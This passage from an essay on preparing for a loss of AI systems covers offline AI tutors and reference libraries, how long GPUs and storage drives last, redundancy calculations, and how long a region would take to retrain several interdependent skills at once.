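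Models that run at home are not far behind the best. The research group Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the leading ones of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it said the real gap might be somewhat longer because developers often tune small models for benchmarks. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) describes using a model almost as large as Gemma 4 31B on his own laptop.

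Most people who keep offline copies seem to be hobbyists or people preparing for disasters. Project NOMAD is free software that puts Wikipedia, textbooks, school courses, medical references, maps and an optional AI model on a computer. The recommended setup has 32 GB of memory and a 1 TB drive. Similar commercial products cost between $169 and $699. According to the website Starry Hope, more than 43,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub by mid-November 2026. Starring a project only bookmarks it, so the figure doesn't show how many people have installed the software.

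These libraries cover general knowledge and school subjects. A hospital would have to add its own slides with confirmed diagnoses, its pass marks and the manuals for its microscopes, and nobody else is likely to do this for it.

#### How long the machines would last

Estimates of how long AI chips last vary. In *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025), the data scientist David Bader puts the failure rate of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, at about 9% a year. At that rate, 62 out of 100 would still work after five years and 39 after ten. Another estimate in the article is that AI chips may physically last five to ten years.

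Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, provides better data. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 of Titan's older GPUs and recorded 4,220 failures, or about 22%, many of them after roughly three and a half years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) found that reliability depended strongly on how well the machine got rid of heat. Keeping a stored tutor cool and running it only when learners need it should therefore help it last.

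Goedecke argues in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that GPUs in constant use probably outlast the three years some people give as their limit. He points out that Google has reported running its own AI chips for eight years, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020. He traces the three-year claim to an anonymous source whom a research firm had probably paid for an interview. Companies often replace chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, a reason that would matter less to people who couldn't buy new ones.

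Buying several machines makes it much more likely that one will survive. If each has a 62% chance of working after five years, the chance that at least one of three will work is

1 − 0.38³ = 95%

Here too the calculation assumes independent failures. One flood could destroy all three if they were in the same basement.

The stored files also need care. The storage company Backblaze (2026) reports that 1.36% of its more than 344,000 hard drives failed in 2025, so a few copies on separate drives should be fairly safe. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* explains that the industry standard requires a consumer drive at the end of its rated life to keep its data for only one year without power at 30°C. But SNIA, a storage industry association, says that fears of unplugged drives losing data within days came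 from a misreading, and that consumers are highly unlikely to see such a loss. Checking the copies once a year and replacing old drives would remove most of the risk.

#### What the reply leaves open

Storing several models is a weaker safeguard than storing several hard drives, because models can share mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that AI tutors from the same company taught in similar ways. Even models from different companies may have been trained on the same faulty text. Suppose two models each get 5% of lessons wrong. If their errors are independent, both get the same lesson wrong once in 400 lessons (0.05²). If four-fifths of each model's errors come from a shared source, both are wrong on at least one lesson in 25. A learner who treated their agreement as proof would be much too confident. Textbooks that practitioners wrote before AI offer a more independent check, but participants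 in Li and colleagues' study had a textbook and still missed most of the errors.

Replacement chips would be hard to make. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) says the most advanced factories cost tens of billions of dollars and depend on specialised know-how that is hard to replicate. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the supply chain for AI chips as extremely concentrated, so damage to a few sites could stop most production.

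Stored machines could probably last long enough for people to build one new chip factory, if they still knew how to build and run it. But engineers could lose that knowledge by handing the work to AI. Countries that had stopped building nuclear reactors took far longer than planned to build new ones, and the same could happen with chip factories. A stored AI tutor would therefore give people several years to relearn skills, but they might not be able to replace the machines it runs on.

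Somebody also has to keep the stored machine running. Project NOMAD advertises a two-command installation that needs no experience with its operating system, but the installer downloads files from the internet. If a drive failed after the network was gone, the owner would have to replace it and reinstall everything from saved copies. That would be hard for people who have always asked an AI model how to fix a computer, because the model would be on the broken machine.

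A yearly drill would expose most of these problems while people can still fix them. The organisation could disconnect the building from the internet and ask someone who did not set up the machine to rebuild it from spare parts and printed instructions. It could then have a beginner take a lesson on it.

### When many skills go at once

A laboratory that loses one skill can borrow a teacher, send work to other laboratories and retrain its most capable staff. If the same AI model also ran the power network, the waterworks and the pharmacy, all of them would need help at once when it failed. The teachers would already be busy, and every organisation would want to retrain the same capable people.

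Some skills also depend on others. People learning to treat water need running pumps to practise on, and people learning to repair pumps need electricity to test them. The time to recover all the skills is therefore at least as long as the longest of these:

- the courses that must follow one another, added together
- the total weeks of learning, divided by the number of learners
- the total weeks of teaching, divided by the number of teachers

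Suppose a region needs to relearn how to run its power network, repair pumps, treat water and test blood. Each skill requires a 12-week course with 10 full-time learners and one teacher. The region has 20 suitable learners and, on a generous estimate, three teachers who can each teach any course.

courses in sequence (power, pumps, water) = 3 × 12 = 36 weeks

learners = (4 × 10 × 12) / 20 = 24 weeks

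teachers = (4 × 12) / 3 = 16 weeks

The region needs at least 36 weeks, and more teachers or learners would not shorten that. A portable generator would, by supplying electricity for one practice pump. The pump course could then start immediately, alongside the power course, and the region could finish everything in 24 weeks.

That figure assumes the teachers do nothing but teach. In an emergency, they would also be among the few people who could keep the services going. If they spent half of each week on that work, their 16 weeks of teaching would take 32, and the shortage of teachers would delay the recovery even with the generator. The region would have to decide how many patients or repairs could wait so that its experts had time to teach.

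The region would also have to decide what to teach first. It should probably start with the skills needed soonest, but a less urgent skill may have to come earlier if an urgent one depends on it. Some needs are too urgent for any course. People can't go without safe water for the 12 weeks it takes to train someone to treat it, so the region would need tankers, bottled water or a few people who had never stopped practising water treatment.
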